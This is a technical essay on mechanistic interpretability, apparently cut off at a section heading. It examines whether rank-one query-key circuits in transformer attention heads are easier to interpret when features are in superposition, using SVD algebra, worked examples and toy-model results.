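# Does low query-key rank make attention heads easier to attribute under superposition?

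## Attention scores, query-key rank and superposition

An attention head moves information from one position in a text to another within a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models. At each position, the head compares vectors to compute how much weight to put on that position and each earlier one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer a network's computations from its parameters and activations, want to explain why a head at a given word put most of its weight on a particular word.

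Head 4.11 of GPT-2 small (layer 4, head 11) mostly attends to the token just before the current one. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, split its comparisons into 64 parts, each pairing one direction at the current position with one direction at the earlier position. Across 256 prompts, when the head put more than half its weight on a single token, it relied mainly on one of the 64 parts. If a head compares tokens along a single direction at each position, we may be able to tell what it looks for by interpreting those two directions, depending on how many things the model stores along each.

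### How a head computes its scores

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token position it keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In GPT-2 small this vector has 768 entries.

For the comparison, each head has two matrices, $W_Q$ and $W_K$. The matrix $W_Q$ turns the residual stream $x_q$ at the query position (where the head is gathering information) into a query vector. The matrix $W_K$ turns the residual stream $x_k$ at a key position (where information might come from) into a key vector. Both have the same length, the head dimension $d_{\text{head}}$, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The attention score is the dot product of the two, scaled down:

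$$\text{score}(q,k) = \frac{(W_Q x_q)^\top (W_K x_k)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}} = \frac{x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K .$$

The softmax function then exponentiates all the scores for one query position and divides each result by their total. The resulting weights, which sum to one, are the attention pattern. Each weight therefore depends on all the scores for that query position. If three key positions score 2, 0 and 0, the first gets about 79% of the weight. If the second position's score rises to 4, the first position's weight drops to about 12%, though its score is still 2.

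*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) divides an attention head into two circuits. The QK circuit, summarised by $W_{QK}$, sets the attention scores, and the OV circuit determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to. The paper justifies treating them separately with a thought experiment in which one runs a model once to record its attention patterns, then runs it again with those patterns frozen. In a model made only of attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens, and the frozen patterns fully specify where each head attends. Query-key rank concerns only the QK circuit.

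Real models complicate the formula a little, but the limit on rank still holds. Many add constant offsets to queries and keys, which Franco and Crovella handle by appending a 1 to every residual vector. Most rescale the residual stream before a head reads it. Many newer models use rotary position embeddings, which put a rotation between $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$ that depends on the distance between the two positions.

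### Why the rank has a ceiling

In GPT-2 small, a head's $W_{QK}$ is a 768-by-768 matrix with almost 590,000 entries, but its rank, the number of independent direction pairs in it, is at most 64. This is because the head computes scores from query and key vectors with only 64 dimensions each. $W_K$ maps the 768-dimensional residual stream to the key vector, so the residual stream at the key position can change in at least 704 independent directions without affecting this head's attention. The same holds on the query side.

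The singular value decomposition, a standard way of taking a matrix apart, makes the pairs explicit:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^\top, \qquad \text{score}(q,k) = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{64} \sigma_i\,(u_i^\top x_q)(v_i^\top x_k).$$

Each $u_i$ is a direction on the query side and each $v_i$ a direction on the key side. The $u_i$ are orthogonal to one another, as are the $v_i$. Each term multiplies a reading along $u_i$ at the query position by a reading along $v_i$ at the key position, and the singular value $\sigma_i$ sets the strength of the pairing. Head 4.11 has 64 such terms. A rank-one head would have only one, defined by two directions in the residual stream. Those two directions take 1,536 numbers, compared with 98,304 in the $W_Q$ and $W_K$ matrices of an ordinary GPT-2 small head.

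### Features, and more of them than dimensions

Naming a direction means saying which feature it stands for. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, usually as a direction in the residual stream. Examples are that the text is French or that the last token was a title such as "Aunt". Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to find, and they work with several. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, require a vector that keeps the same geometry and meaning and plays some role in the model's computation. On either account, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present.

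Such a sum can include more than 768 features. In superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite orthogonal. This causes interference, because a reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it. Interference stays low when features are sparse, because rarely present features seldom occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were sparse enough, it represented all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

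They also proposed measuring how crowded a feature's direction is by projecting every other feature onto it and summing the squared projections. The sum is zero if all the other features are orthogonal to that direction. If it is one or more, the other features can together activate the direction as strongly as its own feature does. For five unit vectors arranged in a regular pentagon, the sum is 1.5.

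A direction is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and a head is polysemantic if it does unrelated jobs in different texts. A polysemantic head need not have polysemantic directions, because it could do each job through a separate pair of directions that aren't polysemantic. A head that does only one job could still use a polysemantic direction.

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers estimate one. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that they train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

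$$x = \sum_i a_i d_i + b + \varepsilon .$$

Here the $d_i$ are the dictionary directions, most of the strengths $a_i$ are zero, $b$ is a constant, and $\varepsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary does not capture. A head computes its attention scores from all of $x$, including the error. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) splits these scores among pairs of SAE features, so it also needs terms for the constant and the error.

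### Four things called low rank

Writers on attention use "low rank", or similar terms, for at least four different things. Much confusion comes from treating evidence for one as evidence for another.

The simplest cause of low query-key rank is a small head dimension. The model's designers set this dimension before training, commonly at 64 or 128, and the rank of a head's query-key matrix cannot exceed it. A trained head may use fewer dimensions than this limit allows.

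A trained $W_{QK}$ may also have a few large singular values and many small ones. One can check this from the weights without running the model. In the simplest toy model of Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, a head with ten available dimensions learned to respond to one pair of features, and its trained $W_{QK}$ had one large singular value.

The score on one particular input may use few singular direction pairs even when the matrix has many strong ones, as Franco and Crovella saw in head 4.11. Across the GPT-2 small heads they studied, 20 or fewer pairs mattered to a given score, and often only two or three. They point out that a low-rank $W_{QK}$ doesn't account for this. In the later paper, Franco and colleagues tested this by keeping each head's singular values, rotating its singular directions at random and recomputing the terms. The rank and the spread of singular values stayed the same,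 but the scores were no longer concentrated in a few terms. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, the largest terms often belonged to some of the smallest singular values. A pair with a small singular value can dominate a score if the residual stream is large along its two directions, so keeping only the top few singular values could discard the terms that mattered.

The last is a low-rank table of feature pairs. Its rows are query-side features, its columns are key-side features, and each cell holds the amount that pair adds to the score. Kamath and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku a short text that introduces an Aunt Mary Sue and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary". The model completed the name with "Sue", and they found two separate interactions behind the attention scores. Query features for "Mary" interacted with key features for "token after 'Mary'", and "name of aunt or uncle"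 features on the query side interacted with features of the same kind on the key side. The cross terms were weak, so the table has a rank of at least 2.

If $W_{QK}$ has exact rank $r$, then each score uses at most $r$ direction pairs, and any feature-pair table has rank at most $r$, however many features it lists. In GPT-2 small, for example, a table with ten thousand features on each side has a hundred million cells but a rank of at most 64. However, a score that uses only one direction pair does not imply that $W_{QK}$ has low rank, because the head may use a different pair on the next prompt and may need all 64 over a large body of text.

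Low rank in a table is also different from having few filled cells. A rank-one table can have a number in every cell, while a table with entries only down its diagonal has as much rank as it has entries, even though it is easy to describe ("each feature matches its counterpart"). The induction head, which attends to whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, is roughly a diagonal case. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah describes its QK circuit as matching a query feature X with a key feature "the previous token was X", for every X. This comparison needs many directions, although it can be explained in one line.

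Two other papers use "rank" in further senses. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) recovers the rank of a single feature within a head's query-key space, which may be above one even for a feature with a simple name. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* (2026) concerns the rank of token-by-token matrices computed on actual text, and also shows how much the result can depend on the measure used. For GPT-2's attention patterns on texts of 1,024 tokens, the median "stable rank", which one dominant singular value pulls down towards one, was 1.18, while the median "effective rank", which also reflects a long tail of small values, was 314.

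### The hope and the counterpoint

The hope that low-rank heads will be easy to interpret goes back to Elhage and colleagues (2021), who observed that heads work in small subspaces of the residual stream, so two heads can easily write to separate subspaces and never interact. For one-layer models, they could multiply the token embeddings into $W_{QK}$ to get a table of every token against every other. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, that table has 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind, but they were optimistic that the right matrix decomposition would reduce it. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) argue more directly that if a head's matrices are decomposed into rank-one components, each component writes along a single direction, which is easier to interpret than a 64-dimensional space.

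Even researchers who hope that low query-key (QK) rank will make attention heads easier to attribute don't expect this to work for every head. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues list as an open question whether the units of attention need more than one dimension in the QK circuit. They expect a rank-one QK circuit to be enough for a skip-trigram, a rule such as "if 'keep' came earlier and the current word is 'in', predict 'mind'". They allow that induction may need a higher rank, since matching any token with its own earlier occurrence takes more than one direction.

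The counterpoint comes from the 2022 work on superposition, though the 2021 paper anticipated it. That paper estimated that, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and all of them communicate through it. If the residual stream holds more features than it has dimensions, a direction that a head reads can mix several features, and reducing the head from 64 directions to one doesn't separate the features mixed in the remaining direction. Olah recalls that in 2021 there was no way to extract features from superposition, which is why the framework relied on eigenvalues. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) now treats the resulting "interference weights", connections that exist because features overlap, as a central obstacle. A general account of what a component does has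 to deal with these weights, although an explanation of a single example can avoid them.

Even when the residual stream as a whole is in superposition, the particular directions a given head reads may not be crowded. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, crowding began among the less important features, and the most important ones kept their own dimensions longest. Franco and colleagues argue that training also aligns a head's singular directions with the features it uses and separates those features from the rest. How easily a head can be attributed therefore depends on whether the directions it reads are crowded, which is an empirical question.

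The answer also depends on what "easier to attribute" means. It could mean fewer numbers, such as two readings instead of 128, which low rank provides by definition. It could mean that each reading tracks one property a person can state and check against new text. Or it could mean that the explanation correctly predicts how the head's attention shifts when the named feature is removed and everything else is left alone. Kamath and colleagues ran a test of this last kind on a prompt about an Aunt Sally. They removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from the "Sally" token, only where a chosen set of heads computed their scores, and the model stopped completing the name and offered generic aunts' names instead.

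Head 4.11 mainly uses one of its 64 pairs of directions. Franco and Crovella interpret this as fitting the head's role, since detecting an adjacent token appears to need only one dimension. But that role is inferred from the head's behaviour, and a dozen other features could lie partly along the same two directions without changing the number of pairs it uses.

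## What the algebra of a rank-one head implies

If $W_{QK}$ has rank one, the sum over singular direction pairs has a single term. Letting $\sigma$ absorb the division by $\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}$, the attention score is

$$\text{score}(q,k) = \sigma\,(u^\top x_q)(v^\top x_k).$$

This formula depends on a token only through the number $u^\top x_q$ when the token is the query and $v^\top x_k$ when it is a key. If two tokens have the same values for both numbers, replacing one with the other doesn't change the head's attention, however much their residual vectors differ in other directions.

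### One ordering of the keys

Suppose three earlier tokens have key readings of 3, 1 and −2, and $\sigma = 1$. A query with a reading of 1 gives them scores of 3, 1 and −2. A query with a reading of 2 doubles the scores, which concentrates the attention but keeps the order. A reading of 0 spreads the attention evenly, and a reading of −1 reverses the order. No query puts the most weight on the middle token, whose share never rises above about 34%. A query can only multiply one fixed set of scores by a number, which reverses their order if the number is negative. At rank two the key readings become points in a plane, and a query can give the highest scores to keys in any direction in it. Five tokens at the corners of a pentagon could then each get the most attention from some query.

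We can explain where a rank-one head attends in a given text by sorting the tokens once by their key readings and then noting the sign and size of each query's reading. This still works when the readings have constant offsets. An offset on the key reading adds the same amount to all of a query's scores, and *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) points out that the softmax ignores any such constant. An offset on the query reading only changes how strongly, and in which order, the head attends by default.

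With rotary position embeddings, the attention score is no longer just the product of one number from the query token and one from the key token. If $W_Q$ and $W_K$ both have rank one, each token still contributes one number, but the rotation adds a third factor that varies with the distance between the tokens. This factor can change sign, so the same query can give higher scores to high key readings at one distance and to low key readings at another.

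Rank one also removes an ambiguity about what to interpret. In a GPT-2 small head, which has no rotary embeddings, multiplying $W_Q$ by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and $W_K$ by the transpose of its inverse leaves every score the same, so the separate entries of a query vector have no meaning of their own. (*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) shows that far fewer such changes are possible with rotary embeddings.) With a head dimension of one, the only remaining freedom is to multiply the query reading by some number and divide the key reading by it. This rescaling leaves the directions $u$ and $v$ unchanged, apart from a possible flip of sign. However, according to *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026), it changes the gradients of the query and key weights in opposite proportions, so a ranking of heads by gradient size can change while the model computes exactly what it did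 before.

If $W_{QK}$ has rank two or more, there are infinitely many ways to write it as a sum of rank-one matrices. The singular value decomposition picks one by requiring orthogonal directions, but the model's features need not be orthogonal. A rank-one $W_{QK}$ is already a single term, so there is no decomposition to choose.

### Two lists instead of a grid

Now write each residual vector as a sum of features, $x_q = \sum_i a_i f_i$ and $x_k = \sum_j b_j f_j$, where $a_i$ and $b_j$ are the features' strengths. The score becomes

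$$\text{score}(q,k) = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j T_{ij}, \qquad T_{ij} = \sigma\,(u^\top f_i)(v^\top f_j),$$

and $T$ is the feature-pair table. With $m$ features on each side it has $m^2$ cells, but a head of rank $r$ needs only about $2mr$ numbers to fill them. For 10,000 features, that means 20,000 numbers at rank one and 1.28 million at rank 64, compared with 100 million cells. At rank one, an interpreter can read two lists, one saying how much each feature moves the query reading and the other how much it moves the key reading.

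The same formula limits what the head can compute. For any two query features and any two key features, the four scores form a two-by-two table whose diagonals have equal products. If a rank-one head scores 1 when a French query meets a French key and 1 when a German query meets a German key, the two mixed scores must also multiply to 1, so at least one mismatch scores at least as large in magnitude as the matches. The same constraint prevents a single rank-one head from producing the "Aunt Mary Sue" pattern.

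### Why no direction reads one feature alone

The reading $u^\top x_q$ equals $\sum_i a_i\,(u^\top f_i)$, a sum over every active feature. For $u$ to read $f_1$ alone, it would have to be orthogonal to all the other features. If a $d$-dimensional residual stream has more than $d$ features in general position (any $d$ of them are linearly independent), then at least $d$ features remain besides $f_1$, and they span the whole space. Only the zero vector is orthogonal to the whole space, so no direction reads one feature alone. This applies to each of an ordinary head's 64 query directions as well as to a rank-one head's only one.

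With $d$ or fewer independent features, a head can read one feature without interference from the others, but the direction it reads along may differ from the feature's own. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish a feature's representation vector, which the model adds to the activation when the feature is present, from its probe vector, the direction used to read it. In their example, the representation vectors for "cat" and "happy" are not orthogonal, but each probe is orthogonal to the other feature's representation vector, so both features can be read perfectly. The $u$ of an attention head is a probe in this sense. If two features lie 20° apart in a plane, the direction that reads only the first has a cosine of 0.34 with that first feature. Someone who named $u$ after the feature closest to it in direction could therefore pick the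 wrong one.

Franco and colleagues arrived at a similar distinction by studying what training produces. They proved that a head whose targets depend on one pair of features ends up with a rank-one $W_{QK}$ whose query direction is proportional to $\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1$, where $x_1$ is the query feature and the matrix $\Sigma_X$ describes how the query-side features are spread over the space. Multiplying by the inverse turns the direction away from what the other features share with $x_1$. For two independent features in a plane, the resulting direction is exactly the clean probe. When the features are spread evenly in all directions, it is the feature itself. When the features outnumber the dimensions, some mixing remains.

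How much has to remain depends on how many features are active at once. Garg and colleagues proved that if at most $k$ features are active in any input, the number of dimensions needed to read them all by dot products to within a fixed error grows roughly as $k^2$, ignoring logarithms. If the decoder can be nonlinear, about $k$ dimensions are enough. An attention head reads by dot product, so it needs the larger number. A residual stream could therefore hold features that a suitable algorithm would recover perfectly but that no single head could read cleanly.

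### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest case that shows the trouble has three features of length one in a plane, 120° apart:

$$f_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad f_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad f_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right).$$

Suppose the head reads $f_1$'s direction on both sides, so $u = v = f_1$, with $\sigma = 1$. The three features then have readings of 1, −½ and −½, and the feature-pair table is the outer product of that list with itself. For comparison, the right-hand column below shows a rank-two head whose $W_{QK}$ is the identity matrix.

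| Query feature meets key feature | Rank-one head | Rank-two identity |
|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ meets $f_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $f_2$ meets $f_2$, or $f_3$ meets $f_3$ | ¼ | 1 |
| $f_1$ meets $f_2$ or $f_3$, either way round | −½ | −½ |
| $f_2$ meets $f_3$, either way round | ¼ | −½ |

The label "attends from $f_1$ to $f_1$" would be misleading for the rank-one head, because the head can give the same score when $f_1$ appears on neither side. If the query holds $f_2$ at strength 2 and the key holds $f_3$ at strength 2, their two negative readings multiply to a score of 2 × 2 × ¼ = 1, the same as when $f_1$ meets $f_1$ at strength 1. Swapping $f_2$ for $f_3$ at the same strength also leaves the score unchanged, because their readings are equal. Choosing another direction creates a similar problem with different features. A direction at right angles to $f_3$ gives $f_3$ a reading of zero, but it reads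 $f_1$ and $f_2$ at equal size with opposite signs.

The identity head needs twice the rank, and its singular vectors don't help explain it, because any two perpendicular directions serve equally well. Yet its rule is simple: "attend to the same feature". In larger spaces, a simple rule can need much higher rank. *On the Benefits of Rank in Attention Layers* (2024) considers the rule "attend to the nearest neighbour", which is just as short. One full-rank head can approximate this rule to any accuracy. With heads of rank $r$ in a space of high dimension $d$, reducing the relative squared error to $\epsilon$ takes at least on the order of $(d/r)^{1/\epsilon}$ heads, or $(d/r)^2$ for an error of one half. In the paper's experiments, full-rank transformers learned the task easily, but low-rank ones did not. An interpreter who insisted on rank-one parts would have to describe a great many heads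 instead of stating one short rule.

### How much crowding to expect

The plane is an extreme case, since real residual streams have hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in $r$ dimensions have a typical cosine magnitude of $1/\sqrt r$. In GPT-2 small's 768-dimensional residual stream, that is 0.036. Projecting the same two directions into a random 64-dimensional subspace, which a head's query space might resemble, raises it to 0.125. In 4 dimensions it is 0.5. In 1 dimension the cosine is always +1 or −1, because two numbers have either the same sign or opposite signs. By this measure, lowering the rank makes superposition worse. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in a large model, a head whose key projection brings nearly orthogonal features close together.

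But cosines leave out length, which carries most of the information at rank one. If $u$ points along $f_1$ in 768 dimensions, $f_1$ has a reading of 1 and a random other feature has a reading of about 0.036. Two such features, one on the query side and one on the key side, score about 0.0013. To match the score of $f_1$ with itself, each would have to be present at about 28 times the strength, whereas twice the strength was enough in the plane. The larger risk is that many small readings add up. Fifty other features active at strength 1 with random signs typically shift the reading by about 0.26, and 200 shift it by about 0.51.

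Sparsity therefore removes much of the concern about any single score, because few of the features that overlap with $u$ are active at once. It helps less with a general claim about the head, which has to cover rare combinations of features that no one has yet seen.

The effect of interference on a rank-one head also depends on which side it enters. Query-side interference can only sharpen, soften or reverse the head's preference among the keys, while key-side interference can move individual keys up or down the order.

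The softmax suppresses small scores, though less well in long texts. Suppose one token matches and scores 8 while the other 99 score 0. The match gets 97% of the attention. If interference raises all the other scores to 1, the match still gets 92%. With 9,999 other tokens, it gets 23% without the interference and 10% with it. A head that works over long contexts therefore needs either larger margins between scores or less interference.

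One could also reply that learned features are not random, so a calculation with random directions may overstate the crowding. In Franco and colleagues' toy models, training pushed the features a head uses to right angles with the rest, which supports this reply. Measurements on the token vectors of real language models give it less support. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on the output layers of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. They found that every token has a vector and that these vectors overlap, with the overlap shrinking in inverse proportion to the model's width. The squared cosine between random directions shrinks in the same way, so the trend is no evidence that wider models keep tokens further apart than chance would. However, it provides little evidence about the particular features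 that a given head uses.

### Whether "polysemantic" depends on the dictionary

In the three-feature example, one could defend the rank-one head by changing the dictionary of features. If the dictionary had an entry for "$f_2$ or $f_3$", the head would read one entry when the number is positive and another when it is negative. The same move would make any direction monosemantic, since one can always add the direction itself to the dictionary and name it. If all dictionaries are equally good, calling a direction polysemantic only means that it doesn't match an entry in one's own dictionary.

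*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives reasons to think that some dictionaries are better than others. Suppose that a dictionary describes every activation exactly using at most $K$ features at a time, that the features in any such group can be told apart using the activation, and that all combinations of $K$ features occur in enough variety. Then every other dictionary that meets the same standard must sometimes use at least $K$ features at a time, and any dictionary with fewer entries must sometimes use at least $2K$. Adding an entry for a mixture of features cannot lower that maximum. The paper compares this to inventing the word "sidewalktree" because one always sees a tree beside a sidewalk, which saves a word until one has to describe a tree standing alone.

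They then tested the theory's prediction that larger SAEs should keep most of the features smaller ones find. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 entries had matches in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 entries. Between pairs of SAEs trained on different kinds of data, 26–59% of features matched. Principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions of greatest variation, usually produced no matches and never more than 15%. These results come from two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, so the residual stream that an attention head reads could behave differently. Still, they make it hard to argue that SAE features are just an artefact of dictionary size.

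Even if a unique dictionary settled which features exist, people might not be able to name them. *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises the possibility that a model has true atomic variables but many of them match no concept a person would find meaningful. We might then be unable to explain what a head does even if it reads exactly one of these variables.

A direction can be polysemantic even in a space with no superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of orthogonal features that don't line up with the neurons. The equivalent for a head is a $u$ that lies halfway between two orthogonal features and responds equally to both. The model has room to keep them apart, and perhaps training combined them because the head should respond to both in the same way. It would be a mistake to describe the combination as an error in the head or to name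 only one of the two features.

### The dispute over polysemantic neurons

The counterpoint assumes that models pack unrelated things together. In late 2026 several researchers disputed this for neurons, the units of a transformer's MLP layers, which alternate with its attention layers. Each neuron applies a nonlinear function to a weighted sum of its inputs. In October the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its classic examples. One neuron in an image model was famous for responding to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, but Cammarata now thinks it detects V-shapes. He attributes most apparent polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron branches out into related cases. For example, a language-model neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain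 "iy".

In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. He estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023 he could interpret only 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, but the blogger thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that this figure is not directly comparable with the Qwen3-32B estimate. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a fairer comparison. It reports that Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL and found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons.

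Cammarata himself says that much depends on what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's standard is too low and that several of its examples still look polysemantic, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Goodfire's follow-up study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), relied less on judging whether meanings are related. The researchers wrote short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and gave them to a second model, which distinguished passages where a neuron would fire from random text with 95% accuracy. They also found that switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations on each pass raised Qwen's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single dominant role, but some were polysemantic.

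Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the output instead of what makes them fire. It found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to text about a password cracker and to text about a Gospel's author. Its inputs make it look polysemantic, but in both cases it adds the name "John" (the cracker is called John the Ripper). Similarly, a head's query direction might respond to features that look unrelated because they all direct attention to the same kind of token.

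None of this work measures the directions that attention heads read, and there are reasons to expect those to be more crowded. A neuron's nonlinearity can cut off weak inputs, so a little interference has no effect, whereas a head reads linearly and passes every overlap on to the score. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition-type compression in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because the residual stream needs it much more and superposition everywhere would create too much noise.

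Clean neurons could even make the residual stream more crowded. Neurons far outnumber its dimensions, so if most of them write distinct concepts to it, their output directions cannot all be orthogonal.

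## Toy models in which the true features are known

In a toy model, researchers choose the features, so they can check which ones an attention head reads along each direction. Two groups have trained single attention heads this way, and their results seem to conflict. Franco and colleagues represented 20 features in 10 dimensions and found that the head's singular directions still lined up with individual features. Lee, Belinkov, Viégas and Wattenberg, in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, found heads that mixed features even when the input vectors had more than enough dimensions to represent them separately.

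### An attention head added to the toy autoencoder

Franco and colleagues started from the toy network of Elhage and colleagues (2022), which stores $N$ features as directions $w_1, \dots, w_N$ in a space of $D$ dimensions. In each token, each feature is active with probability $p$, at a random strength between 0 and 1. The token's vector is the sum of the feature directions weighted by these strengths, $r = Wf$. The network then tries to recover the strengths from the vector:

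$$f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top r + b), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} = \lVert f - f' \rVert^2 .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which removes some interference. The reconstruction loss penalises whatever interference remains.

The added head scores a query token $r$ against several key tokens $s$ in the usual way, as $r^\top W_{QK}\, s$. The researchers set the attention pattern they want through a matrix $T$:

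$$\text{target score}(r,s) = \sum_{i,j} T_{ij}\, f_i^{(r)} f_j^{(s)} .$$

$T$ is a handwritten table of feature pairs. The attention loss is the cross-entropy between the head's pattern and the pattern that the target scores would produce, and the total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}}$. Training adjusts the feature directions and the head's weights together, so the directions can adapt to the head.

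The first run had 20 features, 10 dimensions and a head dimension of 10. Without the head, the features settled into ten pairs, one per dimension, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. The researchers then added the head with a single nonzero target, $T_{01} = 1$, so it should attend when the query contains feature 0 and the key contains feature 1. After training, the head had one large singular value, whose query direction matched feature 0 and whose key direction matched feature 1. Both features had also moved to right angles with all the others, which left 18 features to share eight dimensions.

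A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions and 20 attended pairs, with targets falling steadily from 26 to 7. All 40 attended features aligned with singular directions, and the singular values followed the order of the targets. The attended features again became orthogonal to the rest. If each of the 40 has its own dimension, the other 60 must share ten dimensions, or six features per dimension, up from two. The directions this head reads are free of interference because the superposition has shifted to features it doesn't use.

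Pairs aligned one at a time, starting with the pair that mattered most to the attention loss. In a run with four attended pairs, the first query direction settled around step 1,500. The second kept shifting until about step 4,000, and then the matching feature abruptly moved too. The proposed explanation is that the attention loss pulls singular directions towards features while the reconstruction loss pushes features apart. There is a proof of a version of the second effect for two features on each side. With $W_{QK}$ fixed and a penalty on overlap, the second key feature ends up perpendicular to the first, as long as some perpendicular arrangement fits the attention targets as well as any other arrangement.

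### Why the reading direction can differ from the feature

Their Theorem 1, the source of the direction $\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1$ in the previous section, covers the opposite case, in which the features stay fixed and only the head learns. Call the query-side features $x_1, \dots, x_N$ and the key-side features $y_1, \dots, y_N$, and let $\Sigma_X = \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ and $\Sigma_Y = \sum_i y_i y_i^\top$, both invertible. If the head should attend only to the pair $(x_1, y_1)$, training has a unique optimum, of rank one:

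$$W_{QK} = \alpha\,(\Sigma_X^{-1} x_1)(\Sigma_Y^{-1} y_1)^\top .$$

In a corollary for isotropic features (spread evenly in all directions), $\Sigma_X$ and $\Sigma_Y$ are multiples of the identity, so the head reads exactly along $x_1$ and $y_1$.

The theorem is somewhat weaker than its informal statement. In the informal version, the target score is 1 when both features are present and 0 otherwise, but generally no $W_{QK}$ can produce those scores when there are more features than dimensions. The formal proof therefore takes its targets from the rank-one matrix above, which is the least-squares approximation to the ideal table, and shows that training recovers this matrix and no other. Because the targets already have the rank-one form, the toy runs are better evidence on whether training produces it, since their targets came directly from $T$.

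An example from brain imaging explains the inverse matrices. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) imagine one sensor that records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, and a second that records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second recording from the first, which gives the sensors weights of 1 and −1. Reading those weights as a map of where the signal is would wrongly place it at both sensors, because the second weight is only there to cancel the heartbeat. Multiplying the weights by the covariance of the recordings gives the correct map.

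An attention head's query direction works the same way. Take three unit-length features in a plane, $x_1 = (1, 0)$, $x_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x_3 = (0, 1)$. A head that reads along $x_1$ gets readings of 1, 0.6 and 0 from them. The direction $\Sigma_X^{-1}x_1$ is tilted about 16° away from $x_1$. Scaled so that $x_1$ still gives 1, it yields 0.37 from $x_2$ and −0.29 from $x_3$. This lowers the summed squares of the two unwanted readings from 0.36 to 0.22, the lowest sum any direction can give under this scaling. The tilt therefore reduces the mixing overall but adds a reading of $x_3$.

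Even where the corollary applies, a singular direction can match a feature perfectly and still be polysemantic. The three features 120° apart in the previous section are isotropic, so a head trained on the first should read exactly along it, with a cosine of 1, but it would also read the other two at −½ each. The directions in the toy runs were clean because the features were free to move and ended up at right angles.

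Real features do not seem close to isotropic. The researchers' Theorem 2 guarantees approximate alignment when the deviation from isotropy is small, but if the deviation is equal on both sides, the theorem guarantees nothing above about 0.11. Using SAE dictionaries as a stand-in for the features of GPT-2 small, they measured deviations between 10 and 55, depending on the layer. They then tested this range by freezing a set of toy features, stretching the space along one random direction and training only the head. The average cosine between features and singular directions stayed above 0.75, and multiplying the singular directions by $\Sigma_X$, as in the brain-imaging remedy, brought them closer to the features.

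That is encouraging, though a cosine of 0.75 still leaves an angle of 41°. The set-up was also favourable, because the eight attended features were at right angles to one another and to everything else before the stretch, and the stretch affected only one direction. An SAE dictionary with 24,576 entries in 768 dimensions is unlikely to have such a simple structure.

### Where alignment breaks down

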